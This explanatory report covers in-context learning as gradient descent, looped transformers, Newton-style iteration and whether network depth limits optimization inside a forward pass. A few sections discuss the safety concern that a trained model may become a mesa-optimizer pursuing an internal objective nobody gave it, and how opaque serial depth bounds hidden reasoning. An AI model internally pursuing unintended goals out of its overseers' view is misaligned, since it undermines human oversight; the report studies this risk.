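# Network Depth and Looped Transformers as Limits on Optimization Inside a Forward Pass

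## What is an optimization step inside a forward pass?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, predicts what comes next in a text by passing the text through a series of layers. Engineers choose the number of layers, called the network's depth, before training. Optimization means looking for a solution that scores well on some measure, usually by repeatedly improving a first guess. Some trained transformers do small optimizations of this sort while they process an input, and in the best-understood cases each layer does about one round of improvement.

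If that pattern holds more widely, depth limits how much optimization a network can do before producing an output. This limit matters to AI safety because of a long-standing worry that models may search internally for ways to meet objectives nobody gave them. It also matters for the design of looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly and so can run deeper without adding parameters.

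### Layers, training and inference

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. A layer changes these vectors by adding something to them, in two stages. Attention computes, for each token, a weighted sum of information from other tokens, with weights that depend on how well their vectors match. A small feed-forward network then works on each token's vector separately. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer takes a vector h and computes

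h′ = h + Attention(h), then h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′).

In both formulas, the layer keeps the old vector and only adds to it. Iterative algorithms also update a current value by adding a correction to it.

Standard attention uses the softmax function to convert the matching scores into positive weights that sum to one. Most proofs on this subject leave out the softmax. The simplified version is called linear self-attention. Its output is a polynomial in the input, so mathematicians can compare it term by term with the formula for another algorithm.

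The network's weights are the numbers inside its attention and feed-forward parts. Training changes them through a very large number of small updates, and they stay fixed during inference, the ordinary use of a finished model. A forward pass is one run of the network, with the weights held fixed, from its input to its prediction of one next token. To write a paragraph, a model runs one forward pass per token and appends each result to its input. A long chain of reasoning can therefore pass through the text the model has already written, where people can read it. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent computations that does not pass through anything readable. In an ordinary transformer, it grows with the number of layers.

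A language model with fixed weights will often do better on an unfamiliar task when its input includes a few worked examples. This is called in-context learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2023) studied a simplified form of it. Most inputs contained ten example pairs generated by a hidden linear rule, followed by a query whose answer the network had to predict. Each input used a new random rule, so the network never saw the same task twice in training. Training searched for weights that worked across all such tasks, while the network learned each particular rule during the forward pass, without any change to its weights.

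### A least-squares problem with numbers

The hidden-rule task is an instance of least-squares regression, the standard problem of fitting a linear formula to data. Suppose the input holds two examples, (6, 0) → 6 and (0, 2) → 2, and the model has to predict the value at (3, 1). A linear rule multiplies the two inputs by coefficients w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. The rule w = (1, 1) fits both examples exactly, so the answer for (3, 1) is 3 + 1 = 4.

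An algorithm that does not know this can start from w = (0, 0) and improve. It needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the current rule fits. For N examples with inputs xᵢ and targets yᵢ, the least-squares loss is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

At the starting point the loss is (36 + 4)/4 = 10. The gradient of the loss points in the direction in which it rises fastest, so a gradient step moves the other way:

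w ← w − η · (1/N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ,

where η is the step size. The gradient at the start is (−18, −2). With η = 0.1 the first step leads to w = (1.8, 0.2), which overshoots on one coefficient and barely moves the other. Repeating the step gives the following.

| Gradient steps | w₁ | w₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 6.40 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 4.10 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.68 |
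| 10 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| 21 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.0009 |

Progress is slow because the loss curves much more sharply along w₁, where its curvature is 18, than along w₂, where it is 2. A step size above 2/18, about 0.11, would make the error in w₁ grow with every step, but a step size small enough for w₁ shrinks the error in w₂ slowly. The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, here 9. With the best fixed step size, each step multiplies the error in this example by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), which is 0.8, so 21 steps bring both coefficients within 1% of the solution. At κ = 100, the factor is about 0.98 and the same accuracy takes 231 steps.

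A preconditioner, a matrix that rescales the gradient before the step, can remove the difficulty. Dividing the first entry of (−18, −2) by 18 and the second by 2 gives (−1, −1), and subtracting that from the starting point gives (1, 1) in a single step. But someone has to know the curvatures, or an earlier computation has to find them.

The example also shows that a step count means little without a named algorithm. A network as accurate as the exact rule would match one preconditioned step, or more than 20 plain gradient steps. The useful quantity is therefore the number of effective steps, which is how many steps a named reference algorithm needs to match the network's error.

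A transformer's weights are fixed during a forward pass, so an optimization step has to change the token vectors. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that the step can change the targets instead of w. Moving w from (0, 0) to (1.8, 0.2) has the same effect on the loss as keeping w at zero and subtracting the new predictions, 10.8 and 0.4, from the targets 6 and 2. The targets become −4.8 and 1.6, and the loss is again 6.4. If each token's vector stores one example, a layer can take a gradient step by adding −10.8 to one entry and −0.4 to another, and the paper proves that a single layer of linear self-attention can do this. The same update changes the query token's empty answer slot from 0 to −5.6, and flipping the sign gives the prediction after one step, 5.6. A second layer that applies the same rule to the new entries reproduces the second row of steps in the table.

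### Stacks and loops

Gradient descent repeats one rule, but an ordinary transformer cannot repeat a layer. To run ten identical steps, it must store the rule ten times, in ten sets of weights. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) makes this link between depth and size explicit in its definitions, where each added layer brings both more computation and a new set of parameters.

A looped transformer breaks the tie by applying the same block of layers several times with the same weights. In the notation of *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026), slightly simplified, with X for the token vectors at the start, the two designs are

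ordinary stack: F_L(… F₂(F₁(X)) …)

looped: F₁(… F₁(F₁(X)) …).

In the first line, each F is a different layer. The second line applies one function repeatedly, and the number of applications is the loop count. This function may be a single layer or a group of layers. Many recent designs loop only the middle of the network. *Looped Transformers as Optimizers* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as a prelude of ordinary layers that prepares the input, a shared block that runs R times, and a coda of ordinary layers that produces the output.

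The ordinary model in *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026), a study of small language models, has twelve distinct layers. The looped versions store four layers and run through them 3, 6 or 12 times, which makes 12, 24 or 48 layer applications. Each pass also adds the original token vectors back in, so the input does not fade as the loop continues. The paper cautions that 48 layer applications are not equivalent to 48 layers, because repeating four layers twelve times is more restrictive than stacking 48 different ones. A designer can run the whole stack and start again, or run each layer several times before moving to the next. Both orders use the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation.

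The stored weights don't depend on the loop count, according to the definition in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), so a user can run the model with more loops than it had in training. The extra loops may or may not help. The vectors may settle at a fixed point, a state that applying the block again leaves unchanged. Gradient descent in the example has a fixed point at w = (1, 1), where the gradient is zero and further steps don't change w.

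Huang and colleagues show that each pass through the basic loop can be written as a gradient update of the token vectors on a local objective. Their construction treats the block's output as a target, takes an objective that rewards agreement with that target, and sets the decay of the old state so high that the target replaces it. Any block fits this description, including one that computes nothing useful. This generality is an advantage for designing better loops, which is how Huang and colleagues use the framework. But it makes the framework too weak as evidence that a given network optimizes something, because the framework does not identify an objective independently of the block's output. The evidence is stronger in the least-squares case, where the loss is known beforehand and an observer can check whether it falls from layer to layer as the reference algorithm predicts.

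### Models that are themselves optimizers

The safety interest in this topic goes back to Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, policies) for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimizer under this definition, because the search took place in its designer's mind and the cap itself runs none.

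Training a neural network is optimization in this sense because it searches possible weights for ones that lower a loss. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer. A trained network that also runs an optimization process, with its own objective, is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", as the counterpart of "meta"). Its objective can differ from the base optimizer's. In their toy example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to look for doors or for red things. Both objectives earn the same reward in these mazes, so the difference would show only if a door were another color, such as blue.

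Von Oswald and colleagues apply the term to their own regression networks, which fit a linear rule by gradient descent in the forward pass. This use of the term is fair, but the case is very mild. The inner objective is squared error on ten examples, which is close to the training objective, and a solution consists of a handful of coefficients. The worry in the 2019 paper is about systems that search over plans in the real world.

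### Steps and power

An internal optimizer's strength depends on more than the number of steps it takes. This strength is usually called optimization power, meaning how far a process improves a solution over its starting point. Hubinger and colleagues measure it in bits, as the number of times the optimizer can halve the search space. They take the idea from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which looks at how small a target a process hits within the space of possible outcomes. To calculate it, one divides the number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved by the total number of outcomes, then takes the negative base-two logarithm. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later forum post, gives an example in which reaching the second-best of eight outcomes counts as 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good.

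The measure suits a search through a list better than it suits gradient descent. In the discussion under *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of the relevant part of the 2019 paper, one reader asked how many times gradient descent halves the search space, but granted that a better measure is hard to find. Another suggested taking the negative logarithm of the fraction of all parameter settings whose loss is no higher than the loss reached, but acknowledged that a continuous, unbounded space has no size to divide by. The result therefore depends on which reference region or probability distribution one chooses.

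The idea only partly works in the least-squares example. If w is confined to a large square around the solution, the rules with a loss of at most ℓ fill an ellipse of area πℓ/3. Each plain gradient step multiplies both the loss and the ellipse's area by 0.64, which gains slightly under two thirds of a bit. At κ = 100, the gain per step falls to about 0.06 bits. A single preconditioned step reaches the exact solution, which makes the measure infinite. The total also depends on the size of the square, although the gain per step does not. A square with four times the area adds 2 bits without any change to the algorithm. So the same number of steps can provide very different amounts of optimization power, even on a problem with two unknowns.

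Optimization power also doesn't measure the number of steps. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that the metric doesn't account for the number of trials, or for how many of them had to happen one after another. Questions about depth require that sequential count, which has to be measured separately.

### The depth-limit argument

With these terms in place, the argument that depth limits internal optimization comes down to three premises.

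1. A layer performs about one step of an optimization algorithm.
2. Engineers fix the number of layers before anyone uses the model, so a forward pass cannot take more steps when a problem needs them.
3. Few steps mean weak optimization.

If all three hold, a forward pass can do only weak optimization, so a powerful mesa-optimizer would have to work elsewhere, for instance in the text the model writes. The forum post *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* makes the related claim that the case for expecting mesa-optimizers is much weaker when training chooses among programs that all use a fixed amount of computation.

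The following sections cover the theory and experiments on each premise, starting with the proof that links one layer to one gradient step.

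## Why is one layer counted as one step of gradient descent?

Counting one layer as one gradient step dates from December 2022, when von Oswald and colleagues showed that, with certain weights, one layer of linear self-attention computes exactly the same result as one step of gradient descent. They then trained small networks on regression tasks and found that training produced nearly the same weights. Later papers proved that a single layer of this kind can't do better than one gradient step on such tasks.

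### A gradient step written as attention

Take a linear rule with coefficients W₀ and N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). A gradient step of size η on the least-squares loss changes the coefficients by some amount ΔW. The effect of this change on the prediction for any input xⱼ is

ΔW xⱼ = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ·xⱼ).

Each example contributes its current error, weighted by how much its input overlaps with xⱼ. As the previous section showed, an algorithm can subtract ΔW xⱼ from each target instead of updating the coefficients.

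Linear self-attention has the right form for this. From each token's vector eᵢ, an attention head computes a key kᵢ, a value vᵢ and a query vector qᵢ (which has nothing to do with the query token). It then updates every token by

eⱼ ← eⱼ + P Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ·qⱼ),

where P is one more weight matrix. Suppose each token holds one complete example, eⱼ = (xⱼ, yⱼ). In the construction, the key and the query vector both copy the input part of the token and blank out the label, so kᵢ·qⱼ equals xᵢ·xⱼ. The value has zeros in the input part and the current error W₀xᵢ − yᵢ in the label part. P multiplies everything by η/N. The head then adds zero to the input part of token j and adds

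(η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ·xⱼ) = −ΔW xⱼ

to its label part, which is the required change to the target. Attention updates all tokens in parallel, so one head corrects every label at once. The query token starts with −W₀x in its label slot, and the same update turns this into minus the new prediction. A sign flip at the output gives the answer.

A softmax would break this equality, because the attention weights would no longer be the dot products xᵢ·xⱼ. The construction also isn't unique, because only certain products of the weight matrices affect the output, and a factor can move from one product to the other without changing it. Trained weights can therefore differ from the constructed ones and still produce the same output.

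### One layer by hand

In the two-example problem in the previous section, the inputs were at right angles, so each token's correction depended only on its own label. Three examples with overlapping inputs show how attention mixes them. The hidden rule is w = (2, 1), and the inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the labels are 2, 1 and 3. The query is (2, 0), so the right answer is 4. Gradient descent starts from W₀ = 0 with η = 1.5, so η/N = 0.5. Because W₀ = 0, the values are minus the labels, or −2, −1 and −3.

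The first token's input has dot products 1, 0 and 1 with the three inputs. The head adds 0.5 × (−2 × 1 − 1 × 0 − 3 × 1) = −2.5 to the token's label, which falls from 2 to −0.5. For the second token, the dot products are 0, 1 and 1, so the label changes by −2, from 1 to −1. For the third, they are 1, 1 and 2, so the label changes by −4.5, from 3 to −1.5. The query's dot products are 2, 0 and 2, so its slot goes from 0 to −5 and the prediction is 5.

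One step of ordinary gradient descent from w = 0 gives the same result. It moves w to (2.5, 2), which predicts 5 for the query. Subtracting this w's predictions for the three examples from their labels leaves −0.5, −1 and −1.5, the same numbers that are now in the label slots.

The layer can be stacked because the gradient at any w depends on the labels only through the residuals, yᵢ − w·xᵢ. After the first layer, the tokens already hold the residuals for the updated w, so a second layer with the same weights computes the gradient there, although no token stores w itself. The query's slot adds up the changes from all the layers.

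| Layers applied | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Prediction for (2, 0) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2.33 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | 5 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 3 | −0.125 | −0.25 | −0.375 | 4.25 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 3.75 | 0.01 |

The stack needs one precaution. From the second layer on, the query's slot holds a prediction that has no place in the sum over examples, so the attention has to leave that token out. A mask does this in the version that Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, analyzed. They consider layers that change only the label slots and match tokens only by their inputs, and they let each layer ℓ have its own matrix A_ℓ for comparing inputs. They prove that L such layers carry out

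w_{ℓ+1} = w_ℓ − A_ℓ · (gradient at w_ℓ)

Within this restricted family, a network with L layers performs exactly L preconditioned gradient steps, whatever the matrices are, and cannot do anything else. Each A_ℓ acts as the preconditioner for the step at layer ℓ.

### What training finds

Training may not find weights that implement an algorithm, even if such weights exist. To test whether it does, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on the hidden-rule tasks described earlier, each with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. They drew inputs uniformly between −1 and 1 and added no noise to the labels. Most experiments used 2,048 new tasks per training update. They compared the trained layer with one step of gradient descent from zero, using the step size that gave the lowest average loss over 10,000 tasks.

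On 10,000 validation tasks, the trained layer and the gradient step had the same loss and made nearly identical predictions. The researchers also measured how the output changes with the query input to recover the linear rules behind the predictions, and these rules nearly matched.

Two different algorithms can give similar answers, so the researchers also compared the weights. After they corrected for the free scaling factor, the trained matrices looked the same as the constructed ones. A layer built by averaging the two sets of weights also reached the same loss, which would be surprising if the layers worked in different ways. When inputs came from a wider range than in training, the step size was too large for the sharper curvature, and the losses of the trained and constructed layers rose together.

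The match between the layer and gradient descent depends on training with enough tasks. In another run, the researchers trained on a fixed set of tasks and reused it. The layer did not align with gradient descent when the set had very few tasks, but it aligned almost perfectly when the set had more than about 2,000.

In a test that bears directly on looped transformers, the researchers took a layer trained for a single application and applied it many times. The loss quickly diverged. Gradient descent with its tuned step size also diverged, because the best size for a single step is too large to repeat. When the researchers multiplied each update by a damping factor of 0.75, both methods steadily reduced the loss over 50 applications, and their loss curves matched. The layer had therefore learned an update rule that can be applied repeatedly, but only with an outside correction to the step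 size.

This is strong evidence about a very small system. The network has one attention layer with no softmax and no feed-forward part, and the tasks suit it exactly.

### Looped and deeper models that beat plain gradient descent

With more than one layer, a trained network can outperform the same number of plain gradient descent steps, so one layer no longer matches one step. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a looped model that applies one linear attention layer twice, and it reached a lower loss than two gradient steps with a tuned step size. A model with five separate layers beat five gradient steps and brought the loss close to zero. Both models resembled gradient descent early in training but diverged from it as they improved.

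A variant that the paper names GD++ describes the trained models much better. Along with each gradient step, it changes the inputs:

xⱼ ← (I − γXXᵀ) xⱼ,

where I is the identity matrix, XXᵀ collects the products of the example inputs with themselves, and γ is a small number. A single attention head can do this in the same pass as the gradient step, because its value can carry the input as well as the error. The head transforms the query's input in the same way, so the right answer for the query stays the same.

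The transformation is meant to even out the curvature. If the loss has curvature λ in some direction (here without dividing by N), the transformation changes it to λ(1 − γλ)², which shrinks large curvatures by a greater proportion than small ones as long as γ is not too big. In the example with three points, the curvatures are 3 and 1. With γ = 0.2 they become 0.48 and 0.64, and the condition number falls from 3 to 1.33. The next gradient step, with the best step size, then reduces the error to a seventh of its size instead of a half. But with γ = 0.3 the curvatures become 0.03 and 0.49, and the condition number rises to about 16. The values of γ in the trained looped models were close to optimal according to the paper's analysis of curvature.

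Matching the looped model to GD++ took only one step size and one γ, while matching the five-layer model took a separate pair for each layer. Letting the layers differ helps a lot, since one layer looped ten times did worse than five separate layers. In a larger test, a twelve-layer model with feed-forward networks and four attention heads per layer still closely resembled twelve steps of GD++.

So the number of layers still equals the number of steps if each step is a step of GD++. The same networks do the equivalent of more than one plain gradient descent step per layer. The transformation only helps later layers, so a single-layer network gains nothing from it and closely matches plain gradient descent.

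Ahn and colleagues found that trained networks also use preconditioning. They trained three layers of the restricted kind on tasks with five input dimensions, where the variance of the inputs was 16 times larger in some directions than in another. The learned matrices A_ℓ converged to the inverse of the input covariance, up to scale, and stayed far from the form that plain gradient descent would have. Training provides the curvatures that a preconditioner needs because the many training tasks have the same typical curvature, so the correction can be stored in the weights. A forward pass can then apply the correction without using any layers to compute it.

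When the layers could also change the inputs, the same form of preconditioning appeared together with the GD++ transformation. The steps also grew from the first layer to the last. That makes sense if each transformation leaves the problem better conditioned, so that a larger step is safe.

### Layers that do other work

All of these experiments put each input and its label in one token, but text isn't arranged that way. In the more usual format, an input and its label are consecutive tokens, so no dot product in the first layer can use both as a unit.

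Von Oswald and colleagues showed how one extra attention layer can pair inputs with labels that are in separate tokens. Each token carries a code for its position. The layer uses these codes to match each token with the next one, and copies each label into the token that holds its input. The next layer can then use these pairs to take a gradient step.

The researchers trained a two-layer network on tasks in this format. It matched the loss of one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train as with ready-made pairs. Shortly before the loss dropped, the first layer's output became very sensitive to the neighboring token and stayed insensitive to the rest, as one would expect from a layer that copies labels. The researchers used a softmax in this layer because they could not get a purely linear version to train. They describe the result as preliminary. It suggests that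 the layer count overstates the number of steps whenever a network has to arrange its data first, although here the arranging takes one layer for the whole stack, not one per step.

Another construction from the same period needs several layers for each gradient step. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) uses standard transformer layers, including the softmax and the feed-forward network. It shows that one layer can perform any of four basic operations on the token vectors: moving entries from one token to another, multiplying matrices, dividing, and applying a linear formula. A gradient step on a single example is then a chain of nine such operations. The chain computes the prediction w·x, subtracts the label, multiplies the error by x, adds a term that shrinks w, updates w, and applies the new w to the next input. Unlike the other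 construction, this one stores w explicitly in the token vectors.

The theorem shows only that some constant number of layers is enough for one step, and that n times as many are enough for n steps. This is an upper limit on the number of layers needed, and the trained networks in the same paper clearly do better. At nine layers per example, one pass over the 40 examples in each training sequence would take 360 layers. The best network had 16 layers, and on noiseless problems with eight input dimensions its predictions closely matched those of exact least squares.

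Among the reference algorithms compared, one gradient step came closest to the one-layer networks, but Akyürek and colleagues note that even this fit was poor in absolute terms. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, and those with eight or more matched least squares itself. These comparisons cover only outputs, so they don't show whether a deep network reaches the least-squares answer by many small steps or by some other route. Von Oswald and colleagues similarly point out that nobody has shown that training finds the nine-operation chain.

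### Why a single linear layer can do no better

Both constructions show what a given number of layers can do, but the depth-limit argument needs a proof that a layer cannot do more than one step. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) gives such a proof for a single layer.

Their network is one head of linear self-attention with no feed-forward part, and each token holds a complete pair. The inputs and the hidden coefficients both come from a standard Gaussian distribution, which has the same spread in every direction, and the labels contain Gaussian noise of variance σ². Under these assumptions, every setting of the weights that minimizes the average squared error gives the prediction

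ŷ = η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x),

which is one gradient step from zero.

The proof compares the layer with the best possible predictor. For this noisy task, that is ridge regression with penalty σ², whose coefficients are

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are now the example inputs and y is the list of labels. The average loss of the layer equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's coefficients and ŵ. The layer can't bring this distance to zero. Its coefficients come from sums of products of two token entries, and such sums cannot express a matrix inverse.

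The main step of the proof replaces ŵ with ηXᵀy, the much simpler vector produced by one gradient step. This changes the loss only by a constant.

- The labels are as likely to be positive as negative, so every term with an odd number of label factors averages to zero. Most of the ways in which the layer could combine inputs and labels drop out.
- Rotating all the inputs doesn't change their distribution. This forces the remaining averages to treat all directions alike, so that ŵ and Xᵀy differ in them only by a single factor. The right η is the value that makes this factor come out equal.

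After the replacement, the loss is a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's coefficients and ηXᵀy. The layer can reduce that distance to zero, and must do so to minimize the loss.

The result depends more on how the inputs and coefficients are distributed than on the shape of the hidden rule. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, and the coefficients vary inversely, the best layer takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent. Ahn and colleagues, who proved the one-layer result independently, kept the coefficients evenly spread and got a slightly different preconditioner, with an extra term that makes the step smaller when there are few examples. Mahankali and colleagues show that the best layer still takes one step toward a linear fit when the labels come from a random neural network, because the layer cannot use the extra structure. They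 also cite a proof by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett that an idealized form of training reaches the optimum for linear rules.

Even the best step one layer can take may leave a large error. Without noise, the ideal step size for n examples with d input dimensions is n/(n + d + 1), a value that also appears in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025). A short calculation shows that this step leaves a fraction (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) of the initial squared error. With ten examples and ten dimensions, that is 52%, although ten noiseless examples determine the rule exactly. With 100 examples, it is still about 10%. The 2025 paper proves a matching lower bound, of order d²/n, for every setting of a one-layer network. It also proves that the same network can recover the rule almost exactly if it writes out intermediate results and reads them back as input,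 taking one step each time. For this task at least, the limit therefore applies only to a single forward pass.

The theory is much weaker for deeper networks. Ahn and colleagues prove that two preconditioned steps are optimal for two layers, but only in the restricted family and with symmetric matrices. For more layers, they show that the training loss is essentially flat at the weights that implement preconditioned gradient descent, or GD++ if the layers may change the inputs. The loss can be flat at several points, and they don't prove that this one is the best, though the loss there was close to zero in their experiments, which suggests that it may be. The claim that K layers can do at most K steps therefore has a proof for K = 1, and for larger K only under restrictions that limit in advance what kind of algorithm the layers can run.

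### Softmax, normalization and other tasks

The fit to gradient descent is worse in networks closer to the transformers people use. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax attention head could not match the loss of one gradient step. When the matching scores are small, the softmax weights are roughly a constant plus the linear term that the construction needs, and the constant adds an unwanted offset. A second head can cancel this offset by subtraction. Trained layers with two heads learned to do this and came much closer to gradient descent, but didn't quite match it.

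Layer normalization, a standard component, also hurt performance. It rescales the entries of each token's vector to zero mean and unit variance, which loses information about the size of inputs and labels. One-layer and two-layer networks with normalization did worse than one and two gradient steps, respectively, and adding attention heads helped little. The researchers expect such losses to be negligible in large networks but did not test this.

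More recent theory brings softmax attention closer to gradient descent when the prompt is long. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) compares training a softmax layer on a finite prompt with training a linear layer on an infinite one, and transfers results about in-context regression from the linear case to softmax. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) shows that in the limit of an infinite prompt, a single softmax head gives the output of one gradient step on the average loss over the whole data distribution, up to a positive scale factor that depends on the query. If the label is a single number, this only guarantees that the two outputs have the same sign. Both results are also compatible with the poor fit in the small experiments, because ten examples are far from an infinite prompt.

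Other work has extended the one-step result beyond linear regression. The feed-forward part of a transformer can turn the inputs into more useful features before the attention layer takes its gradient step, and von Oswald and colleagues used this to fit sine waves from ten points each. Their trained transformer behaved much like a conventional network whose last layer had taken one gradient step on learned features. For logistic regression, where labels are categories, *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that a trained softmax layer performs one step of gradient descent with a rescaled gradient, even though its training targets come from ordinary gradient descent.

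*Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (2026) covers fitting curves of unknown shape. Its proof uses some layers to compute powers of the inputs, then approximates each gradient step with one attention layer. *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies the construction to models that look up documents before answering. Its exact result holds for a simplified linear setting, which the paper says is not meant as a literal model of real retrieval systems. These extensions mostly reuse the one-step layer as a building block. They show that a layer can carry out a gradient step in more settings, but add little evidence that it can do no more than one.

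One recent result is an exception to counting each layer as a gradient step. In *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, Hagiwara (2026) notes that it remains unclear whether training produces the gradient-descent constructions in the literature, and builds a transformer with linear attention that approximates the exact least-squares formula directly. The formula requires a division, which linear attention lacks, so the construction uses layer normalization, the same component that weakened the match with gradient descent in 2022. When a network was trained to output the least-squares estimate, with a penalty favoring sparse weights, it mainly used this mechanism. The task is the simplest form of regression, and the training setup may have favored the result, but in a network that works this way, the number of layers does not correspond to a number of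 gradient steps.

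## Can a network do more optimization than its number of layers suggests?

A layer can accomplish much more than one gradient step if it runs a faster algorithm. The standard example is Newton's iteration, which inverts matrices using only multiplication and subtraction. On least squares, k rounds of it leave the same error as 2^k gradient steps, so nine rounds match 512 steps. Transformers trained on linear regression improve from layer to layer at a rate similar to that of Newton's iteration.

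A network can also do less optimization than its number of layers suggests. If it has to improve another deep network that it simulates internally, one gradient step can take dozens of layers. The number of steps in a forward pass therefore depends on which algorithm we use for comparison and on what the network is optimizing.

### Newton's iteration for a matrix inverse

Least squares has an exact solution, which gradient descent only approaches. Let S = XᵀX/N be the matrix of curvatures, where the rows of X are the example inputs, and let b = Xᵀy/N. The best coefficients are w* = S⁻¹b, so the hard part is the inverse. Newton's iteration starts from a guess M(0) for the inverse and improves it with the rule

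M(k+1) = 2M(k) − M(k)SM(k).

For a single number s, the rule becomes m ← 2m − sm², which finds 1/s without dividing. With s = 2 and a first guess of 0.1, it gives 0.18, 0.295, 0.416, 0.486 and 0.4996. The correct answer is 0.5, so the relative error, starting with the first guess, is 80%, 64%, 41%, 17%, 3% and 0.08%. Each round squares the relative error, so progress is slow at first and then very fast.

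Matrices behave in the same way. The matrix I − MS is zero when M is the exact inverse, and multiplying out the rule gives

I − M(k+1)S = I − 2M(k)S + M(k)SM(k)S = (I − M(k)S)².

If the first guess is M(0) = ηI, then after k rounds

I − M(k)S = (I − ηS)^(2^k).

Gradient descent leaves an error of the same form. After t steps of size η from w = 0, its coefficients are

w = (I − (I − ηS)^t) w*,

a formula that *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* also uses. The coefficients from Newton's iteration are M(k)b, which equals M(k)Sw*, so they differ from w* by (I − ηS)^(2^k) w*. Gradient descent has exactly this error after t = 2^k steps.

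The two-example problem at the start of the report confirms this. Its curvatures are 18 and 2, the step size is 0.1, and b = (18, 2). The first guess M(0) = 0.1·I gives w = (1.80, 0.20), the result of one gradient step. One Newton iteration gives (0.36, 0.36) and two give (0.59, 0.59), the same results as two and four gradient steps. Five iterations give the same result as 32 gradient steps, with both coefficients within 0.1% of the solution.

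### Step counts for the same problem

Suppose the condition number is 100 and the error has to fall to a thousandth of its starting value. Gradient descent with the best fixed step size multiplies the error by 99/101 at each step, so it needs 346 steps.

An accelerated method uses the same gradients more efficiently, either by adding momentum or by changing the step size on a schedule. The best schedule comes from Chebyshev polynomials, which stay as small as possible over a given range. After t steps with this schedule, at most a fraction 2/(r^t + r^−t) of the error remains, where r = (√κ + 1)/(√κ − 1) and κ is the condition number. At κ = 100, r is 11/9 and the method needs 38 steps to reduce the error to a thousandth of its original size.

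Each run of k Newton iterations equals 2^k gradient steps, so matching 346 gradient steps takes nine iterations, since eight equal only 256. The table shows the same calculation for an easier and a harder problem.

| Condition number | Gradient steps | Accelerated steps | Newton iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 31 | 11 | 5 |
| 100 | 346 | 38 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 34,539 | 381 | 16 |

The first count grows roughly in proportion to κ, the second to its square root, and the third only with its logarithm. A network that reaches this accuracy at κ = 100 has taken 346, 38 or 9 effective steps, depending on which algorithm we compare it to.

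Even the very restricted layers that Ahn and colleagues analyzed can far outperform plain gradient descent. Each layer has its own preconditioner, so a stack of 38 can store the 38 step sizes of the Chebyshev schedule. A looped layer with one stored step size cannot follow this schedule, although it could carry a momentum term in its token vectors.

Newton's iteration takes fewer steps than gradient descent because it does more work in each one. Once S is available, a gradient step multiplies a matrix by a vector, which takes d² multiplications in d dimensions. A Newton iteration multiplies whole matrices, which takes about 2d³. With 20 dimensions and κ = 100, the 346 gradient steps need about 138,000 multiplications and the nine Newton iterations need 144,000. The total work is almost the same, but Newton's iteration can do far more of it in parallel. A fixed number of layers limits only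 the number of sequential steps, so this kind of algorithm suits a transformer well.

### What trained networks do on linear regression

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether trained transformers improve at the pace of gradient descent or of Newton's iteration. The transformers used the GPT-2 design, with 12 layers, eight attention heads per layer and softmax attention. The tasks had 20 input dimensions, up to 40 examples and no noise in the labels.

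A network normally produces a prediction only at its last layer, so the researchers froze the trained network and fitted a new linear readout to each layer's output. They then compared the errors of each layer's predictions with those of a reference algorithm after one step, two steps and so on. Each layer's best match was the step count at which the two sets of errors had the highest cosine similarity, meaning they pointed most nearly in the same direction.

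From layer 3 to layer 9, each additional layer matched about three more Newton iterations. The last few layers had already reached the least-squares solution. Over the same layers, the number of gradient descent steps needed to match each layer grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. Conjugate gradient, an accelerated method that adapts its steps to the data, also converged more slowly than the network.

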